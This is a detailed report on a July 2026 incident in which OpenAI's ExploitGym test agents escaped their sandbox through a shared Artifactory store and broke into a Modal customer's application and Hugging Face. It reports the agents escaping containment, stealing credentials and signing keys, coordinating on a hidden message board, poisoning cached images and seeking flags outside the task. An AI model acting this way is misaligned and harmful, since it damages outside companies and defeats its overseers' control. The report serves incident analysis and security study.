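# The July 2026 OpenAI agent breach of Hugging Face and a Modal customer's application

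## The test, the companies and the course of events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and attacked outside systems. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base to break into Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. No human directed the attack. The agents were working through a benchmark called ExploitGym and went outside it to look for ways to get a passing score.

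Early reports described a single model or agent. Axios' first-day headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), was typical, and six days later Hugging Face's engineers still wrote of "the agent" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

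An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools such as a command line, so it can act over many steps. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and working memory, so a breach "by one model" can also be a breach by 700 agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these test runs, and the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority.

### The organizations involved

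OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built the models, ran the test and owned the environment the models escaped from. Hugging Face, the main victim, detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing where it came from.

*OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Modal's technology chief had confirmed the compromise of an account there. The agents controlled one customer's container, a sealed-off unit of software running on Modal's machines. The customer had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Agents also used an account on a storage service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1.

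JFrog makes Artifactory, the software package store that the agents got out through. OpenAI ran its own copy, separate from the cloud version that JFrog sells. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the notes for a later Artifactory release credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight security flaws.

METR studies the abilities and behavior of AI agents, and Redwood Research works on keeping AI systems under control even when they misbehave. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood investigated what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its technical findings.

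### How an ExploitGym task works

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack built on that flaw. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be difficult, since many flaws do nothing worse than crash the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its 898 tasks are all drawn from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

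For each task, the agent receives the target program's source code, a description of a specific vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The target runs in a separate container. The flag, a secret string that no legitimate request can reach, is stored on the target's side. To read it, the agent has to make the target run code with powers the agent should not have. The agent then submits the flag to the scorer, an automatic program that decides whether the agent passed.

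One of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved targeted V8. The triggering input was five lines of JavaScript that produced only a harmless error message on the normal version of the program. The agent found that the same flaw, given a different kind of object, let it read memory that should have been off limits. It then found a way to read memory anywhere in the program, took control of what the program did next, and made it run the small helper that prints the flag. Wang and colleagues had turned off several standard defenses for this task. When they turned the defenses back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its code.

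Under the published rules, an agent passes only if it captures the flag and a second AI model confirms that it used the specified vulnerability. The second model checks this by reading the agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning, actions and results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted. It captured the other 90 in unintended ways, usually through a nearby flaw that was easier to use. In a few cases, the agent had concluded that the specified vulnerability led nowhere and looked for another way in. Those agents stayed within their assigned target, but this habit of seeking other routes was already visible two months before the incident.

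OpenAI's in-house version of the scorer left out the second check, on how an agent had obtained the flag. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary published alongside the technical report, confirms this. The agents had read the published rules and assumed the check was in place, and much of what they went on to do was an attempt to get past it.

ExploitGym is hard. The best model in the original paper solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit, and some of the specified vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. Many of the tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym, an older benchmark in which an agent only has to reproduce a known flaw. Because of this overlap, CyberGym material could help an agent stuck on ExploitGym, and both Modal and Hugging Face had some.

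### Why the safeguards were off

Companies that offer AI models to the public use filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests. When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard instructions, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. A test like ExploitGym run with these filters on therefore measures the filters rather than the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

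Laboratories want to know what the underlying model can do, because that tells them how strong the safeguards need to be before release. OpenAI gives this as its reason for running ExploitGym without the filters. Even then, a model may refuse a task because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did on 36 tasks in the original experiments. But OpenAI's test agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that the company uses in its products. There is good reason to measure a model this way, but protection then depends mostly on the test environment.

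### The test environment and the two models

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, the ready-made components from which programmers assemble most programs. They therefore requested packages from Artifactory, which could reach the internet, and it fetched each package and kept a copy. All the agents shared the same store, and it did not hide one user's activity from another. This made Artifactory a weak point, because supposedly separate agents could notice each other there and might be able to use it to reach systems outside the sandbox.

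The agents needed credentials and zero-days to get further. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or system. The agents found some that people had left exposed on the public internet and stole others from the machines they entered. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone first exploits it. The agents found zero-days in Artifactory and in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets.

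Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal research model, which METR calls HPIM and OpenAI's summary calls IM1. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and only a small number of staff used it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model of similar scale. One of these agents repeated the attack that let outsiders run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, appears only in the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

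### The course of events

The problems began during training, well before the July test. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a stray file into Artifactory on 20 April and first messaged other agents on 12 May. The dates below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's record of key events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file: the first message-board post |
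| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator rights in Artifactory |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks Artifactory out; OpenAI's rebuild over the next two days wipes the message board |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over the CyberGym application on Modal |
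| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |
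| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned a different break-in. Until then, neither company knew everything that had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "autonomous AI agent system" and said that the company did not know which model was behind it. The connection emerged almost by accident, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

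### The evidence and who held it

That match of credentials is also the best cross-check in the case, because the two companies collected their records separately. Hugging Face's own investigation had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account. Its engineers reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They retrieved the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal and compared them with their own platform's logs, so their record starts on 9 July, two days before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server.

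Almost everything else comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigators worked there for six days, using data that OpenAI supplied and within dates that OpenAI chose. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and their job did not include checking its claims. They interpreted the agents' messages and reasoning independently, but when the two reports agree, it is often because both rely on OpenAI's data.

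For the weeks before 7 July, and for OpenAI's handling of its own alerts, there is little to set against the company's account.

| Evidence | Who held it | Period covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | OpenAI | 20 April to 20 July | METR did not check the account OpenAI drew from them |
| Forensic reconstruction | Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Limited to actions its staff could recover; no view inside OpenAI |
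| Agents' messages | OpenAI, which gave METR a copy | 8 to 13 July, as METR analyzed them | Agents also used other channels, and had administrator rights over the store before OpenAI made the copy |
| Agents' recorded reasoning and actions | OpenAI, which gave METR about 1,300 transcripts | 7 to 13 July | Small gaps in most transcripts, faked tool results in about 7%; AI models did most of the reading |
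| Training records and later experiments | OpenAI | Training in spring and early summer; experiments after the incident | OpenAI chose and reported them itself; some results are preliminary |
| Alert history | OpenAI | Late May to 19 July | Outside METR's remit; OpenAI's own review was unfinished in August |
| Public statements | OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog | 16 July to 26 August | The early ones rest on incomplete investigations |

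## How the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment

The agents got out through Artifactory, the package store they all shared. Agents had been misusing it for weeks before the July test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that they had taken control of the store. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy and resumed testing. Agents reached the internet again just under 47 hours after the new copy went live.

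Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI's system logs, as OpenAI presented them in its August technical report. CrowdStrike's checks covered what the models did inside OpenAI's network, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report which findings CrowdStrike confirmed. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and its remit excluded both the incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems.

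### The intended boundary

OpenAI ran its training and testing in a research service that gave each run its own container. Inside the container, an agent could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately, with settings that varied between sets of tasks. Some runs were meant to have no internet access or tools, while others needed a few packages or limited browsing.

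For some runs, OpenAI supplemented Artifactory with WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central rules. These controls were meant to keep agents off prohibited sites and let staff trace what a model did on the network. OpenAI says they balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

This design blocks the agents' direct route to the internet but leaves an indirect one, because Artifactory is allowed to make outside requests for them. The agents are therefore isolated only as long as Artifactory fetches nothing but packages from approved sources. If an agent can choose the address Artifactory requests, it can read outside pages, and perhaps send data out, without its own container connecting to the internet.

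This kind of flaw, which security engineers call server-side request forgery, lets someone get a trusted server to send requests on their behalf. An agent can also use it to get to internal systems that are closed to the agent, if the server can reach them.

Sharing the store was a risk even without a software flaw. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as download packages, so they could exchange messages through the store from the start.

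### From a stray file to the open internet

On 20 April, an agent wrote a stray file to Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't explain what the file was for. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it came from a run before the one that started on 7 May, which is usually treated as the beginning of the story. Willison took his dates from a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

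On 8 May, an agent in that training run received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several Google Drive links, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. After looking for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the material through a forged request. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the store.

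An agent made the first known attempt to break through Artifactory during a task that Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, a report on the Black Hat talk, described as a cybersecurity evaluation. The technical report describes it as an office task. If the technical report is right, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

Four days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents probing the store found notes like this one and added their own, which required only the shared credential.

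An agent in the same experiment needed the same protein file, but its run had internet access through WebCache. After several public searches failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face. It found a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed online and used it to look for the file.

Agents got past both services on 26 May. At 18:24 UTC, they first made Artifactory send a request to an outside address, partly by using information from the message board. An internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access around this time, but Artifactory was not repaired until July.

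Other agents were using WebCache that evening to make changes on Hugging Face itself. They had found six exposed user tokens. In less than 80 minutes, they wrote to a repository, created a private dataset and put a small relay program on Hugging Face's application hosting service. They ran a Google search through the relay, then used a second account to set up another relay behind the first. WebCache was meant to give controlled access to web content, but it also passed on requests that made changes on an outside platform.

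Agents had used other people's exposed credentials and set up a relay outside OpenAI more than six weeks before they did much the same in the July attack. OpenAI says the earlier activity took place in an unrelated research workload, and that it has no evidence connecting that activity to the breach Hugging Face disclosed in July.

The agents gained more access during June. In its list of events, OpenAI dates the first request to an "arbitrary" outside destination to 4 June, but the entry for 26 May already describes Artifactory as a relay to arbitrary hosts. The earlier access may have been more limited, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. On 12 June, an agent got Artifactory to query its own internal interface, which returned details of the system. By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory.

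On 11 June, OpenAI began training another experimental model, which it described as "highly persistent", according to Willison. That model also had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier models had left there. OpenAI wrote in its August summary that it had started training several new research models in May and June. One of them became the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Axios instead attributes the May and June activity to a single model.

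### Administrator access and the rebuild

Early on 26 June, agents shared instructions for the forged requests on the message board. That evening, agents working on ExploitGym found a more powerful exploit in Artifactory, where an old function for renewing access tokens did not properly reject a forged token. Agents used this flaw to turn their ordinary shared access into administrator access, and within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts.

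The agents also installed plugins, which are scripts that add functions to Artifactory. The first one ran on 29 June. From then on, agents could run their own commands inside Artifactory, so they controlled the service that was supposed to separate them from the internet.

METR obtained the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes first gained administrator access. The transcript shows the agent discovering other agents' messages, which supports OpenAI's account that there was a message board before the rebuild. For the period between that transcript and 6 July, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR wasn't missing any critical steps.

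The agents overloaded the store, and it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring the service the next day, responders found the unauthorized account, the plugins and other changes. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A security alert had led staff to some of the agents' activity a week before the outage, but the test had been allowed to continue.

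A new Artifactory instance went live at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog the same day. The repairs addressed the routes responders had found, but agents soon got around most of the repairs.

| Route that agents had used | Repair on 5 and 6 July | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes with the shared credential | OpenAI removed the credential from new runs | On 8 July, agents found they could create folders without logging in, and put messages in the folder names |
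| Messages and files already in the store | The new copy started empty | Agents began a new message board on 8 July |
| The token-renewal flaw | OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions | Agents obtained one-year tokens by another path on 9 July, but those gave no administrator rights |
| Plugins and administrator accounts | The new copy replaced the compromised one | A different flaw let agents run commands and regain administrator access on 13 July |
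| Forged requests to outside addresses | OpenAI restricted the kinds of request agents could make | Three attempts failed on 6 July; agents succeeded on 8 July |
| WebCache | OpenAI lists no change | OpenAI sharply reduced access on 20 July |

The token repair fixed the problem it addressed, but agents inside the sandbox could still send requests to a complex program that had internet access, so they needed only one more flaw in that program to get out.

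OpenAI had also kept the same model when it emptied the store. According to OpenAI, the internal research model had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. Deleting the old messages couldn't remove anything the model had learned during that training.

### The escape of 8 and 9 July

Security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Artifactory was once again fetching outside pages for the agents. Many ExploitGym tasks use Chrome's JavaScript engine, so the tracker was a natural place to look for help.

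OpenAI attributes this to a previously unknown flaw, separate from the one that had given agents administrator access. It does not make clear how closely the new flaw resembled the weakness behind the forged requests of May and June, so the repair is hard to judge. OpenAI may have fixed one version of that weakness and missed another, or the agents may have found a quite different flaw.

Each sandbox ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. On 9 July, an agent got out of its container and gained root access, meaning full control, on the virtual machine around it. A second agent independently did the same that night and then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

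A separate control blocked internet access even for an agent that had taken over the parent machine, but Artifactory provided a way around that control. The transcripts METR examined show that by the early afternoon of 9 July, one agent had posted evidence of the break-out on the message board, with code to help others repeat it.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that agents exploited the package store and then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. According to the August record, however, agents were already reading outside pages on 8 July, before any known break-out onto a parent machine. Access through Artifactory was awkward, so agents used public web tools to pass along more complicated requests. They soon moved much of that work to the Modal customer's application, where they could run whole programs.

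### What JFrog confirmed

JFrog, which makes Artifactory, confirmed in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in self-hosted copies of the product that could give unintended internet access. The company released a fix for all its customers. It also described how agents could use a leftover upload credential to create a shared memory.

Security notices that JFrog published on 27 July list the same types of flaw that OpenAI described. One let a part of Artifactory send requests to any destination and return the response. Another could give a logged-in user temporary administrator access, and a third involved weak checks on internal requests. The notices don't show when the agents used these flaws or what the agents did next.

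JFrog rated the flaw that allowed unintended outbound requests "medium" and the flaw that gave administrator access "high". That ranking may be sensible for many customers, but a single unintended outbound request was enough to defeat the isolation of OpenAI's test.

In an August update, JFrog wrote that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but didn't say which event it meant. If it meant the early July outage, the new system was protected against the token flaw, but agents went on to exploit at least three more unknown flaws in Artifactory by 13 July.

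We can't tell how many flaws the agents used from the eight that JFrog's release notes credit to OpenAI staff, because OpenAI said its reports to JFrog also covered flaws its models had identified as part of the company's review.

According to JFrog, the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Only some of that time can have gone into probing Artifactory, but the agents still made far more attempts on it than a small team of human testers could.

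### The poisoned cache and the stolen key

Some agents looked for answers outside the test environment. Others worked inside it and, starting on 9 July, tried to replace the programs they were supposed to break into. Each target started from a container image, which is a stored template for a container. Artifactory kept copies of these images, and a previously unknown flaw in how it stored them let an agent save its own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym one.

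If OpenAI's systems had then started a target from that image, the agent's code would have run automatically on the target and could have given the agent the flag. OpenAI confirmed that the agent had replaced the image in the cache but found no evidence that any run had loaded the false one. METR likewise found from the agents' messages and transcripts that agents seemed able to place modified targets in the cache, but it never saw them get Artifactory to deliver one in place of the original.

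Other runs relied on the same store, so besides the risk of a false test score, a poisoned image could have carried one agent's code into another agent's environment. The attack seems to have stopped one step before that happened.

On 13 July, agents regained administrator access through the part of Artifactory that handles packages for the Ruby programming language. Artifactory turned incoming data back into working objects before checking that they were safe, a flaw called unsafe deserialization. Agents used this flaw to run their own code in Artifactory and steal its signing key.

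Artifactory uses this key to mark access tokens as genuine, so anyone who holds it can produce a valid administrator token. Deleting an account or canceling a token doesn't end the holder's access, because the holder can make another token. By 09:16 UTC, agents had used a forged token to list the store's users, groups and permissions. The key had also been copied to a site outside OpenAI.

METR's evidence supports the claim that agents had administrator credentials by 13 July, though its investigators didn't know what, if anything, the agents did with them. OpenAI says that agents were targeting its internal networks again from 13 to 19 July, but its list of key events has no entry between the morning of the 13th and midday on the 19th. METR noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board, but didn't look into it because it happened outside the period METR was investigating.

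### The cluster takeover of 19 July

On 19 July, OpenAI was testing a different unreleased model, the relative of Astra that had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents found the stolen signing key in parts of Artifactory's cache that were accessible without a login. Earlier agents had also left the material needed to decrypt the key and code for forging tokens. The new agents combined these to make themselves administrators.

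The second group of agents didn't need to discover a new flaw to get out of the test environment. An earlier group had done the difficult work, and its tools were still in place after its test runs ended. The second group could use the results six days later, even though it ran on a different model.

In a separate run that day, agents noticed that their host machine had a recent, publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and broke out of an Artifactory container onto the host. From there, they could move to connected systems. Willison quotes OpenAI's staff describing internal accounts with more permissions than they needed, which made moving between systems easier.

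The agents became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes. At 14:43 UTC, agents used stolen cloud credentials to list and read 956 stored credentials, including Artifactory's master keys and those for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI isn't always clear about which run was responsible for each step.

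Those sensor credentials were for the same tool that had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with monitoring. Agents did use other stolen credentials to create public entry points to OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. OpenAI says neither customer data nor its products were affected.

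Some agents were still working on the test. Shortly before 17:00, one took control of the session that managed its assigned target, then replaced the programs that accepted connections to the target. OpenAI writes that other agents were also connecting to those endpoints. At 17:34, agents captured a flag with a memory-corruption exploit, which OpenAI counts as solving the intended challenge.

Three minutes later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

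## How the agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face had forced the agents out of its own systems a week before OpenAI's cleanup, without knowing who was running them. The agents had got in through the platform's dataset previews. Anyone can upload a dataset, and Hugging Face's servers open it to show visitors the first few rows. Agents uploaded datasets that made those servers expose secrets and, later, run commands. They then moved through Hugging Face's systems mostly by using stolen credentials, one of which gave them administrator rights over more than one Kubernetes cluster.

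### How Hugging Face rebuilt the record

The agents ran much of the attack from the hijacked Modal application, which had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal network. According to the summary Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the application while forcing the agents out, then used the logs to work out individual commands.

They recovered 17,613 actions, the same total as in Hugging Face's online replay of the attack, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. They add up to the same total and, like the replay, peak on the third day.

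| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Taking over the Modal application and setting up ways to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for information, including about the agents' own surroundings |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into production systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

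The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point.

Most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face staff quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which doesn't give an exact percentage. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, Hatagale counts 56 actions that sent data out, or about 0.3% of the total. The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage, though, because the agents obtained 136 keys by reading a single stored object.

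The true number of actions is probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered. Agents could also reach the platform without going through the Modal application. For example, OpenAI describes one agent downloading a large private file through Artifactory.

OpenAI's log is more reliable on which agent did what, because OpenAI could tell its test runs apart. Hugging Face was better placed to know what happened on its own servers.

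### Exposed tokens and a crafted dataset

On 10 July, an agent found 14 user tokens that gave write access to ordinary users' accounts. The tokens didn't give access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but the agents didn't need that yet, because an ordinary user can upload a dataset.

On Hugging Face's production servers, a program called a worker opens each dataset and prepares it for display. Some dataset files can point to data stored elsewhere. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got a worker to open a dataset file that pointed to the worker's own private files. The worker read them and returned the contents through the public preview service.

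The agent obtained production passwords and access tokens this way without running any commands on the server. Agents also copied the worker's source code the same way, which showed them how Hugging Face handled datasets.

To guard against malicious datasets, Hugging Face's software refused to load data from unapproved web addresses. Hatagale writes that this safeguard had blocked an earlier attempt by the agents. But it covered only remote addresses, so it did not block a file on the worker's own disk.

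Within half an hour, agents had posted the stolen credentials on their message board, and agents in other test runs repeated the attack. One got a public screenshot service to load a page that queried Hugging Face with a stolen token, then read a pair of cloud storage credentials from the screenshot. That afternoon, an agent found another flaw that made a worker return a small piece of its memory. The agents now had two ways to extract information, though they could not yet run anything on Hugging Face's servers.

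### From one worker to 41

A template injection flaw let the agents run commands. A template is text with gaps that a program fills in. Hugging Face's software processed templates in a dataset setting that should have held only a number, and it didn't restrict what a template could do. An agent could put code in a template there, and the worker would run it.

OpenAI writes that an agent first confirmed the flaw without using it to run a command. At 16:07 on 11 July, an agent ran a command, which OpenAI identifies as the first known case of an agent executing its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. By then, agents had held production credentials for more than eleven hours.

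The first of the two flaws only exposed files, according to Hugging Face's later timeline and OpenAI's report. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face had said that both flaws let the attacker run code.

An agent then wrote a small program to control the workers. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents never had to contact a compromised worker directly. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 workers.

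This arrangement also let agents share the results. In a separate test run that evening, an agent read four files of worker output from the public dataset without accessing the workers. The output included cloud credentials and some database results, so an outsider who found the dataset could have read them too.

Besides datasets, the agents sent messages through text-sharing sites and more than 100 addresses on a service that records web requests, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the timeline. The agents packaged their messages the same way for each channel, so they could switch when one stopped working. All of this traffic went to legitimate public services, which made it harder to block by address.

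### Administrator access

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and each pod runs on a machine called a node. An agent that controlled a worker controlled one pod. To control the node and every other pod on it, the agent had to break through the separation between its pod and the node.

Hatagale traces this step to a storage component that had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face had no rule against pods with full access to their node, so an agent could create one and take over the node. By 19:53 on 11 July, agents were doing this on 11 nodes. They set the pods up to restart themselves, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents.

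Pods could also request the temporary cloud credentials of the node they ran on. With those credentials, an agent could pose as the node and ask for access tokens belonging to other programs. This was a default that Hugging Face had not turned off.

The 136 keys came from a single read at 20:23. According to Hatagale, they included a key to the company's VPN (the private network staff use to reach internal systems) and a credential for the service that connects staff to clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly used the same credential for several clusters and given it full administrator rights on them. An agent used it at 22:43 and became administrator of two clusters within one second.

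From there, the agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with full access to its node in a separate cluster, then created a pod in another cluster. OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative and node-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they used the shared administrator credential at 22:43, less than seven hours after the first command in OpenAI's log. OpenAI's longer figure includes the further access they gained overnight.

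OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can attack "hardened production environments". Parts of Hugging Face's environment were well protected, but the most important step that evening depended on an administrator credential shared by mistake. Noze argues that the agents spread more through weaknesses in identities and permissions than through flaws in code, and the order of events supports this. The agents needed new software flaws to get in, but a human intruder with the same credentials could then have taken much the same route, probably more slowly.

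### The VPN and private code

The agents used the stolen VPN key to connect machines to Hugging Face's internal network. Intelliway reports that they did this 181 times, with a new machine name each time. Noze says the agents reached 181 devices, but Intelliway's reading fits better because the agents' environments on Modal were short-lived and each new one had to join the VPN again.

Hugging Face restricted access to its source code by network and by login. The agents used the VPN to get past the network restriction and a stolen key for a code-management application to get past the login. Shortly after midnight on 13 July, they downloaded four private repositories. They also took encrypted data belonging to one of the company's bots, along with the full change history of its code.

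OpenAI writes that the agents also modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project's main code. The pull request triggered an automated workflow that contacted an outside address, which showed that the agents could run code in the workflow. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached Hugging Face's live systems.

Accounts of Hugging Face's July timeline make this attempt sound less successful. Intelliway writes that security rules blocked a malicious build script, and noze writes that a review found no unauthorized changes or branches in the code. Both reports could be true even if OpenAI is right that the agents got some code to run in Hugging Face's build system. The blocked script may have been part of a different attempt, and the review may have taken place after the draft and its branch were gone.

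### What the agents took and what stayed protected

Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, the two benchmarks whose solutions the agents were looking for. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches on the dataset server.

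OpenAI's report describes some of this material. One agent downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. Another used a forged token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. It could forge the token because agents had stolen the key that Hugging Face used to mark tokens as genuine. By the evening of 12 July, an agent had brought that file back into OpenAI's test environment.

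One GPT-5.6 Sol agent also read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating AI models. OpenAI doesn't say whether Hugging Face's count of five includes this dataset or the private one from which another agent copied rows. The count covers only customer content, so it leaves out the internal code repositories, the production database and the credentials.

The stolen credentials were probably more dangerous than the files. They included passwords for production databases, several kinds of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and dozens of keys for other companies' services. The agents tested some of the messaging tokens and found that they worked. They also opened an internal storage area.

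Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software packages were clean. This may be the most important limit on the harm, because millions of developers could have run altered models or packages without knowing it. The agents did write to public datasets, which they used to store commands and stolen data. They read the dataset server's internal database without changing it, and noze writes that network records rule out a bulk copy.

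Other defenses also worked. Hugging Face's credential store refused 84 requests, and the agents spent more than seven hours on 12 July trying to reach databases that accepted connections only from approved sources. The agents completed no changes through the cloud provider's own controls.

Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers behind the timeline, saw some caution in the agents' behavior. He told Forlini that they had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The agents may have been careful, but a dry run also reveals whether a stolen credential has permission to perform the action, which is useful to an intruder who is still exploring. Hatagale writes that access rules blocked every real change to the cloud setup, so Hugging Face's permissions would have stopped the agents even if they had not been careful.

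### Differences between the two companies' records

The two companies agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some times and counts. The Hugging Face times below come from the July timeline, as Intelliway reports it.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain full control of the Modal application | 04:01 on 9 July | First commands at 08:30; full control confirmed at 11:34 |
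| Agents gain full control of Hugging Face's nodes | 11 nodes | At least one node |
| Agents obtain the shared administrator credential | 22:43 on 11 July | Shortly before midnight on 11 July |
| Machines on Modal join the VPN | From 01:03 on 12 July | 22:59 on 12 July |
| Agents open the draft pull request | 12 July, after 23:08 | 13 July |

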